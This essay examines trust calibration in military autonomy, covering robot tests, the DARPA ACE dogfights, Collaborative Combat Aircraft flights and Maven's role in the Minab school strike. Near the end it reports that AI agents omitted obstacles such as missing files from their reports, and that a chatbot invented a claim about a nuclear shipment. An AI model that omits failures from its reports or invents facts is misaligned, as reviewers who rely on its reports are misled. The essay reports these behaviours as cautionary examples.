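To measure whether soldiers notice a machine's failures, testers need to know when those failures happen. They should therefore plant some, such as a wrong identification or a drifting position, without telling the crew when to expect them. Accidental failures are still worth recording, but they usually happen too rarely, or under conditions too different, for a fair comparison. An independent tester should choose the planted failures because vendors have an interest in maximising trust (Razin and Alexander, 2024, *Developing AI Trust*).

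Testers can control a robot's failures by having a hidden person operate it. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an exercise in which cadets gave spoken orders to a four-legged robot that seemed autonomous, while a researcher steered it. This method lets testers present every group with the same mistake at the same point. It can show how people respond to a robot's behaviour, but not how reliable the real software would be.

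Reliability also has to vary enough for soldiers to notice. Wilson and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators a target-finding aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time, but this did not produce the intended difference in trust. Fatigue also seemed to matter, as the most tired operators' trust ratings differed most between the two accuracy levels.

In a short test, soldiers may not notice a large difference in reliability between two aids. In ten alerts, an aid that is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of making two or fewer errors, while one that is right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of making two or more. In 40 alerts, the aids would make 12 and 4 errors on average, and their results would rarely overlap. This assumes that errors are independent and that soldiers find out about them.

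Each soldier should also experience both reliable and unreliable behaviour, because comparing separate groups cannot show whether one person can tell the difference. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced pilots could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones. An exercise could test whether infantry can do the same with a robot that navigates well on open ground but badly in woodland.

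Testers should also make communications fail during the exercise. The Department of Defense's *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy* describes a future battlefield where soldiers often have only intermittent communications. If video reaches an operator half a second late and a stop command takes another half second to arrive, a robot moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 metres during those delays, plus whatever distance it covers while the operator reacts. If an enemy jams the link completely, the emergency stop that soldiers asked for may not work at all. Testers should therefore measure whether operators know what the robot will do without a link, and whether they stop relying on old video. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) lists override functions and targeting displays for delayed communications among the laboratory's planned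 studies.

Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with measures of behaviour, and repeating the assessment as the system and its users change. For each decision to rely on the robot or intervene, a log should record:

- the conditions, and whether the link was working;
- what the robot did or recommended, and what its display showed;
- what the soldier did, and how quickly;
- whether the robot was right, and whether the soldier would have done better alone.

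Testers could also ask soldiers to predict the robot's performance. Unlike a trust score of 5 out of 7, a prediction can be compared directly with the result because both are in the same units. For example, an operator might estimate before a mission how many of the next ten woodland runs will need help. If the operator says two and the robot needs help on five, the operator expected too much of it. Asking the same question about open ground would show whether the operator's trust has good resolution, meaning that it changes with the robot's reliability in different conditions.

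Soldiers may behave differently when their lives are at stake. Barth reports that the laboratory's researchers find it hard to give simulated events consequences that are both safe and repeatable. Force-on-force exercises create some pressure because an opponent is trying to win, but the soldiers don't expect to die in them.

An exercise also tests calibration only for the conditions it includes. Razin and Alexander report that testing of Patriot before the 2003 war included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Many friendly flights in the war had features that were missing from those tests. Soldiers who have trained with a robot therefore need to know where and how the Army tested it, so they can be more cautious with it in other conditions.

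## Uncrewed combat aircraft: preparing fighter pilots to rely on them

The US Air Force has ordered armed, uncrewed jets that pilots in nearby fighters command. Research on whether pilots would trust the software that flies such jets began with the pilot still aboard the aircraft it flew. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used dogfighting, or close combat between fighters, as its test problem. DARPA's web page for the programme, *ACE*, lists four aims: to measure, calibrate, increase and predict human trust in combat autonomy. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it because, as Taylor notes, calibration sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the system less.

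### Measuring trust in the cockpit

Taylor's company, SoarTech, led the first phase of ACE's trust research, in which software flew the dogfight. SoarTech looked for signs of trust in pilots' behaviour, such as whether they took over or attended to other tasks, and in their heart rate, sweating and eye movements. A separate program would use the software's record in similar situations to estimate how trustworthy it was. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the first phase measured and modelled pilots' trust, and that the next step was to compare that trust with the software's capability.

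*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports results from real flights. Nine pilots each did a mission-management task while watching software fly their aircraft through simulated combat. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the software, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, and compared these measures with conventional trust ratings. They left it to later work to determine whether the pilots trusted the software too much, too little or appropriately.

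*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a later experiment partly funded by ACE, tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. With it, pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The combat manoeuvres were real, but the software only appeared to be in control, so the flights could not show whether real combat software would deserve the extra trust.

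### The X-62A flights

An AI program beat an experienced fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulated contest, according to *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022). ACE's best-known flights came later and used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (DARPA, 2024) describes the first dogfights in the air between an F-16 under AI control and one flown by a human.

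The team built up to these dogfights in steps. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently, but Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

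If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Pilots need at least 2 seconds to respond to a ground-collision warning, so a safety pilot who waited for a mistake at that range would probably have been too late. The pilot had to intervene earlier or depend on limits in the software. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the ACE team programmed safety rules into the AI, and quotes the head of the Air Force Test Pilot School as saying that the AI agents "performed well in general".

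Twenty-one flights are too few to establish how often a pilot would need to intervene. Even if none had needed an intervention, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights need one. Engineers can also retrain the AI between flights, so one version's record is weaker evidence about the next. The flights showed that AI could control a fighter in a dogfight, but *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not have to deal with real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

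### Hours per disengagement

Javorsek, a former manager of ACE, wanted far more flying with a person ready to take over. He said car companies had driven hundreds of millions of miles over about 20 years trying to get from partial to full automation, while the Air Force was attempting the same with one aircraft and very few flight hours. He proposed equipping whole squadrons of crewed aircraft as test vehicles and tracking their "hours per disengagement", the average flying time between pilot takeovers.

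DARPA and the Air Force have since moved in this direction with a project called VENOM, which fits F-16s with a kit for AI control. DARPA reports that a pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch. It plans to use the aircraft next to test several AI agents in its AI Reinforcements programme.

More aircraft would accumulate flight hours faster. To show with 95% confidence that software needs a takeover less than once in 1,000 hours, a programme must fly about 3,000 hours without a takeover. Six aircraft flying 200 hours a year each would take two and a half years, if nobody changed the software during that time.

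Hours per disengagement also mixes the software's performance with the pilot's judgement. Suppose three squadrons each fly the same aircraft for 1,000 hours, and in each squadron the software makes 20 mistakes that call for a takeover:

| Squadron | Necessary takeovers | Missed takeovers | Unnecessary takeovers | Hours per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 0 | 200 |
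| C | 20 | 0 | 80 | 10 |

Squadron B has the best figure because its pilots missed most of the mistakes. A programme that used this figure alone to decide when to give software more authority would reward overtrust. Testers could replay each flight in a simulator to see which takeovers were necessary and which mistakes the pilot had let pass.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2026

The Air Force has ordered two designs of its new uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), into production. They are General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury (YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 as prototypes). Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that CCAs should start entering service around the end of the decade and the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air.

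Testing moved quickly during 2026. In February, a YFQ-42A followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). In the summer, crewed fighters flew alongside the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A without controlling them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in early October, the first time a fighter pilot had controlled a collaborative combat aircraft in flight.

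Several CCAs then flew together in November with software from Shield AI, holding formation and carrying out tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By December 1, a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

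Two aircraft of each type then flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Emerald Flag concentrates on the networks and command systems that CCAs depend on, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the Air Force unit preparing CCAs for service, said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the full chain of CCA operations and the first time CCAs joined older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power.

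Bartlett expected the exercise to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA", and thought such lessons would be as valuable as finding out whether the radios worked. No results had appeared by December 5. The Air Force had shown that it could move four aircraft across the country to Florida, but not how pilots relied on them during the exercise.

### What the pilot commands and what the aircraft decides

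In the October flight, the F-22 pilot issued what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", which the YFQ-44A's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot therefore did not steer the YFQ-44A, but the phrase does not specify how much tactical choice the software had. "Search this area" and "attack that aircraft from the north" are both high-level directives, but they leave very different decisions to the software. Bartlett mentioned a button that the pilot pushes "to say 'target'", which suggests that pilots will designate targets themselves in at least some missions.

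Pilots have mostly used touchscreen tablets to give these orders. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes a tablet that let an F-22 pilot command an older drone standing in for a CCA. The Air Force's brief description of the October flight does not specify what the pilot's display showed about the YFQ-44A's plans, reasons or uncertainty, which Chen's three levels of transparency cover.

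*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes a simulation that gives some idea of how pilots might respond to such a display. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs against enemy air defences. In each mission they had to identify which of five objects were real targets and which were decoys. A tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score, and the system recommended an attack when the score was above 80%. Participants could also inspect each aircraft's data, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

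Their trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the advice was good or began well, and 2.37 where it was bad or began badly. When accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust did not change significantly. This is worrying for combat, because an enemy may start jamming a CCA's sensors after an hour of good performance. But the study needs repeating, because the paper's design table and results section give different orders of good and bad advice for two of the four missions. The work was also an internal project of CAE, which makes training systems.

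Scielzo and Lin also tried to detect trust from heart rate, but they lost much of the data because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wristband's wireless signal. In the remaining data, pilots' heart rates differed significantly between the half-minutes around each piece of feedback and the rest of the mission. But the difference was less than a tenth of the usual variation, far too small to be used for judging whether a particular pilot trusted the system at a given moment.

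It is not yet clear how many aircraft one pilot will direct. Trevithick cites past proposals of three to eight. Students in Tatasciore's experiment, who had a detailed display and no other work, needed about 11 seconds for each correct decision. If each CCA required one such decision every two minutes, three would take up 28% of a pilot's time. Eight would take up 73%, leaving little time to fly the fighter or check the CCAs' advice.

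When a pilot directs several aircraft, a fault in one may also lower trust in the rest, which researchers call the pull-down effect. This loss of trust would be reasonable if all the aircraft shared the faulty software, but wasteful if only one had a broken sensor. Lyons's small study of fighter pilots and drones examined this effect, and he told PsyPost that others need to replicate its findings.

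### When the link fails

A pilot who loses contact with a CCA cannot take over the controls, as an ACE pilot could. As with the Army's ground robots, jamming can disable the override. The Air Force's description of the October flight does not cover what the YFQ-44A would have done without a link. Designers of uncrewed aircraft have several general options:

| Response to a lost link | What the pilot can expect | Main drawback |
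|---|---|---|
| Fly home by a set route | Where the aircraft will go | The fighter loses its sensors and weapons |
| Circle at an agreed point | Where to regain contact | The aircraft burns fuel and may be easy to attack |
| Continue the last order | The task may still get done | The order may be out of date |

Any of these can support calibrated trust if pilots know which one applies. At 500 knots, an aircraft covers more than four nautical miles in 30 seconds. A pilot who has heard nothing from the aircraft for that long can estimate its position along one path if its plan is known, but otherwise must assume it could be anywhere within that distance of its last reported position. This matters for safety as well as tactics. A Marine Corps officer said in 2025 that keeping such drones from colliding with their crewed companions was still a challenge, according to TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots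 Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*.

A link can also fail in one direction. If the CCA receives an order to attack but its reply never arrives, the pilot may assume the order was lost and send another aircraft. A display could reduce this risk by showing the age of the last message, whether the CCA has acknowledged each order, and which lost-link plan it should now be following. Continuing an attack on a target the pilot chose is different from choosing a new target, which the Pentagon's directive treats as autonomous.

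### How pilots should learn to rely on the aircraft

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks trust should come from simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said in July (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). In a simulator, a pilot can experience a hundred sensor failures or lost links without danger. But a simulated CCA fails only in ways its programmers included, so a pilot could learn how far to trust the simulated aircraft and still be surprised by the real one.

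Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy fighter instructor, accepts the need for simulation but told TWZ that there must be "some element of live flight". He compared it with firing a real missile in training, which Navy pilots do to gain confidence in the weapon. He also wants a CCA to be as predictable as a human wingman, and wants pilots to be able to ask in a debriefing why it acted as it did. Live flights can expose faults that no simulation includes. However, a few successful flights could lead pilots to trust the aircraft more than the evidence supports, and pilots may never see a CCA operating a hundred miles away.

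Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, puts more weight on the pilot's workload. He warned in December that the Air Force could end up "drowning people in the data", and said that pilots in combat need relatively simple decisions. He gave the example of a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use. Unlike a phone user, though, a pilot may have to judge within seconds whether the CCA has misidentified an aircraft. A simple display therefore still has to show the few facts that would make a pilot reject the CCA's advice, such as a failed sensor.

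Pilots as well as engineers should help decide which facts those are. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, argued in a 2022 report for the Mitchell Institute that operators should join the development of CCAs early (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). The Air Force has partly followed this advice. Air Force Materiel Command reports that Bartlett's unit led early experiments by operators to develop tactics during an April 2026 exercise at Edwards.

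Another approach is to widen the aircraft's authority in stages. A U.S. Naval Institute article argued that the Navy should assess its uncrewed aircraft on increasingly difficult jobs, beginning with constrained ones such as refuelling, and that training should include certifying people and machines together. Javorsek similarly praised car companies for releasing simple driver aids before more ambitious functions. A CCA might at first only fly in formation and share sensor data, later propose manoeuvres for the pilot to approve, and eventually manoeuvre freely within an area against targets the pilot has chosen.

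Staging limits the harm from early mistakes, but success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. A hundred smooth refuellings are little help in predicting how software will behave against an enemy trying to deceive it, and they may encourage the complacency that steady automation produced in the laboratory. Pilots would also need to see which permissions are active, because a pilot who remembered last year's limits could make the same kind of error as the Asiana crew. After a major software update, it would be sensible to return the aircraft to an earlier stage until new tests justified the wider authority.

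Simulators can expose pilots to many failures, live flights can check whether the simulators are realistic, and both can provide evidence for giving the uncrewed aircraft more authority.

### Evidence that pilots rely on CCAs appropriately

The 2026 flights established that CCAs can follow a fighter pilot's directives, fly in formation and launch a missile. Whether pilots know when to rely on them is a separate question, which these measurements could help to answer:

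| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Takeovers and cancelled orders, checked against replays | Whether pilots intervene when they need to and otherwise leave the aircraft alone |
| Time spent checking each CCA as its reliability changes | Whether pilots check more when mistakes are more likely |
| Acceptance of correct and incorrect recommendations, counted separately | Whether pilots can tell good advice from bad |
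| Pilots' forecasts of success in different conditions | Whether their expectations match the results |
| Time to notice a lost link, and the pilot's estimate of where the aircraft went | Whether pilots understand the degraded mode |

Highland's team has shown that researchers can collect the first two kinds of behavioural data in flight. Researchers would still need to compare those data with how well the software was performing at the time. Testers would also need to introduce some failures deliberately, as with the Army's robots.

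The Air Force may have good reasons to keep CCA tactics and failure rates secret, but its researchers published their surveys of F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. A similar study of the first CCA squadrons could begin before the aircraft enter service and add the behavioural records that the F-16 surveys lacked.

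## AI recommendations for military targeting

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends what to strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 within a month. One of the first day's targets was a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab.

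### Approving a list of targets

A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it. Maven only recommends targets, so a person must approve an attack, and a reviewer who runs out of time can leave a target off the list. The Pentagon's weapons directive reserves senior review for weapons that select targets themselves, so a missile sent to a location a person has approved does not need it, even if software recommended the location.

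The approval protects people on the ground only if the reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad ones as fast as they arrive. One thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. If a thorough check takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 333 hours, or 14 people working around the clock for a day. A large military could manage that, and planners can prepare much of an opening attack in advance, so targets need not be approved as fast as they are struck. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets.

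The quality of recommendations can also change during a war. In July, the head of US Central Command reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If planners strike the clearest targets first, later recommendations may include more doubtful targets. A reviewer who was right to approve almost everything in the first week could then be wrong to do so in the twentieth.

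### Experiments on automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch gauges and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were always right.

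Professionals make the same mistake. In a 1998 simulator study by the same group, nearly all the airline pilots who got a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied automation bias in national security by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. These results are a reason to test a short course on AI for officers before relying on it. They do not show that such a course would make officers worse, because Horowitz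 and Kahn measured participants' knowledge and did not assign it.

Even random advice from a robot can change people's decisions about whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments in which 558 people decided whether to fire a drone's missile at targets they had seen only briefly. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had to rely on a fading memory of the images because they could not look again, whereas a targeting officer can usually reopen the file if there is time.

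Most of these people were civilians with nothing at stake, and experiments with military personnel have been far smaller. The one closest to targeting is the 2025 simulation in which 14 military pilots directed uncrewed jets. The pilots learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas someone approving a strike may never find out.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the morning of February 28. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified by name 157 people who were killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils.

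The Pentagon has not published an account of the strike. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress in July, but the Pentagon still had not released the findings on November 26. The U.S. government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran and later said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The account below therefore relies on satellite images and on officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

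The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. People familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the school building was on a US target list (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). The land had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Brumfiel (2026) describes satellite images showing that a wall separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

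The fullest account of the investigation is in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which reports what officials told Bloomberg in September. The officials said that bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven contributed to the strike. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

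Press reports also mention ignored warnings. The one that Torpey describes in detail never reached the people who assembled the strike package. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". This does not contradict the officials, because software can work as its makers intended while its users rely on it for something it does not do, as the Asiana pilots did with their autothrottle. But if Maven displayed a classification from before 2017 in the same way as a recent one, its design made the users' mistake easier.

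In some early accounts, the software played a smaller role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and reports that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. If so, "automation bias" may be the wrong term, because a reviewer who saw only the database entry had no contrary evidence on the screen. The officials' later description fits a different error, a false belief about how the system works. Someone who thinks Maven has already looked for contradictions will reasonably spend less time looking for them.

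The record was wrong before anyone put it into Maven, and a team working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. Such a team would have had more time to notice the mistake, since Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, but might still have missed it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies current practice can produce such errors faster.

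The military had also cut the staff whose job was to challenge such assumptions. Teams working on civilian harm across the Pentagon had shrunk by about 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. According to Torpey, no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that experts commissioned by the UN's Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, which it had a duty to do regardless of the software its planners used.

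### Stale data as a hidden degraded mode

When a targeting system's records go out of date, it in effect enters a degraded mode that no display shows. It still runs at its usual speed, its maps load and its recommendations look the same, but more of them are wrong. On the Air France flight, the cockpit did indicate the change to alternate law, although the crew misunderstood it.

Suppose that 2% of the military sites in a database turn into something else each year, and that nobody updates the records:

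| Years since anyone checked the sites | Records now wrong | Wrong entries in a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20 |
| 5 | 10% | 96 |
| 10 | 18% | 183 |

The 2% is invented, but any steady rate of change has this effect. Better software for ranking targets would not help, because it would still rank the wrong entries. Neither would a confidence score computed from the same records. An operator who tested the system against an up-to-date database and found it 98% accurate would trust it too much ten years later if their opinion of it had not changed.

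Operators who watch how the system performs may misjudge its reliability, because a missile that reaches the chosen coordinates looks like a success until somebody finds out who was there. Lewis's main worry is that militaries do not check afterwards. Without such checks, operators count unnoticed mistakes as successes.

AI agents that carry out multi-step work can also hide a loss of data by leaving it out of their reports. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than an earlier one to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions. The tests were not military and are not evidence about Maven, but the same fault would be dangerous in a targeting office. For example, an agent might have to compare the newest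 picture of a site with an older one. If the newest file were missing, the agent might compare two old pictures and report "no change". The reviewer would receive what looks like a completed check and have less reason to doubt the target than if no check had been run.

Language models can also invent information. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The analyst needed a link to the original source. Showing the age of the data would not have exposed the error, because the claim was not based on any data.

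### Safeguards for people who approve targets

The simplest proposal is to show the age of the data beside each recommendation. The age must be counted from the last time anyone confirmed what the site was, because correcting a spelling mistake can give an old record a new date. For the Minab school, an accurate label might have read "use of site last confirmed before 2017". The closest tests are experiments with confidence displays, which helped pilots in icing but not students choosing between vehicles. If every old record carried a warning, hurried reviewers might learn to click past them. At the invented rate of 2% of sites changing each year, more than four in five warnings on ten-year-old records would concern sites that had not changed. A rule that blocked approval of an old record until someone had looked at a recent picture would be harder to ignore, but slower.

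Independent checks have better evidence behind them, most of it about what makes a check independent. Adding a second person is not enough. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss what the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Explicit training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but it did not reduce misses, which matter most when people expect a system to flag bad records.

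A person checking an AI's recommendation needs information the AI did not use, or at least a chance to form an opinion before seeing the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people made decisions with help from an AI. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked the arrangement least. An analyst checking a target could receive only the coordinates and this month's satellite picture, without the label "Revolutionary Guard facility", and write down what is there. That way, the label could not lead the analyst to dismiss a playground in the picture.

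Palantir has since added an automatic check. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and has already caught some. Nobody has published how many it misses. The misses matter because users who wrongly expected Maven to flag stale records now have some reason to expect it, and may look less carefully themselves. Suppose reviewers working alone catch half of all bad targets, and the new check catches 30%. If the reviewers stay as careful as before and the two checks are independent, together they catch 65%. But if the reviewers relax until they catch fewer than about 29% of the bad targets that reach them, more bad targets get through than with no automatic check.

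The evidence for limiting approvals per hour is indirect, and the experiments on time pressure and competing tasks do not suggest a number. At 20 minutes a check, the limit would be three targets an hour for each reviewer, but an empty missile site in a desert needs less time than a building in a city. A limit also does not ensure that reviewers use the time well, and a commander who wants 1,000 targets will be tempted to redefine a check as something quicker. Experimenters could test limits fairly easily by giving intelligence officers the same list at three, six and twelve items an hour and counting the planted mistakes they catch.

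Planting mistakes in an AI's recommendations is a safeguard that other fields have tested. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced some of the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, although this did not guarantee that they would reject a wrong diagnosis. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports respond by inserting artificial pictures of weapons into X-ray scans and telling the screener straight afterwards. A false target on a live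 strike list could kill someone if nobody removed it, so the military should plant false targets in exercises instead.

An exercise needs many planted errors to measure how well an individual reviewer detects them. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 27% to 73%. The errors should also include the kind that is hardest to see, such as a record that is complete and consistent but nine years old.

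The military could record which recommendations reviewers reject and why. Holding people accountable seems to help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid. Officers who expect to be judged mainly on the number of targets they process have a different incentive.

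A rejection rate alone does not show how well a reviewer catches bad recommendations. A reviewer who rejects 60 out of 1,000 at random will let through about 19 of every 20 bad ones, while another with the same rate may have found most of them. A quota would only encourage arbitrary rejections. The reasons for rejection are more useful, provided they stay attached to the target so that the next planner sees them. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019, seven years before the strike, had made such a record, but in a system the planners did not use.
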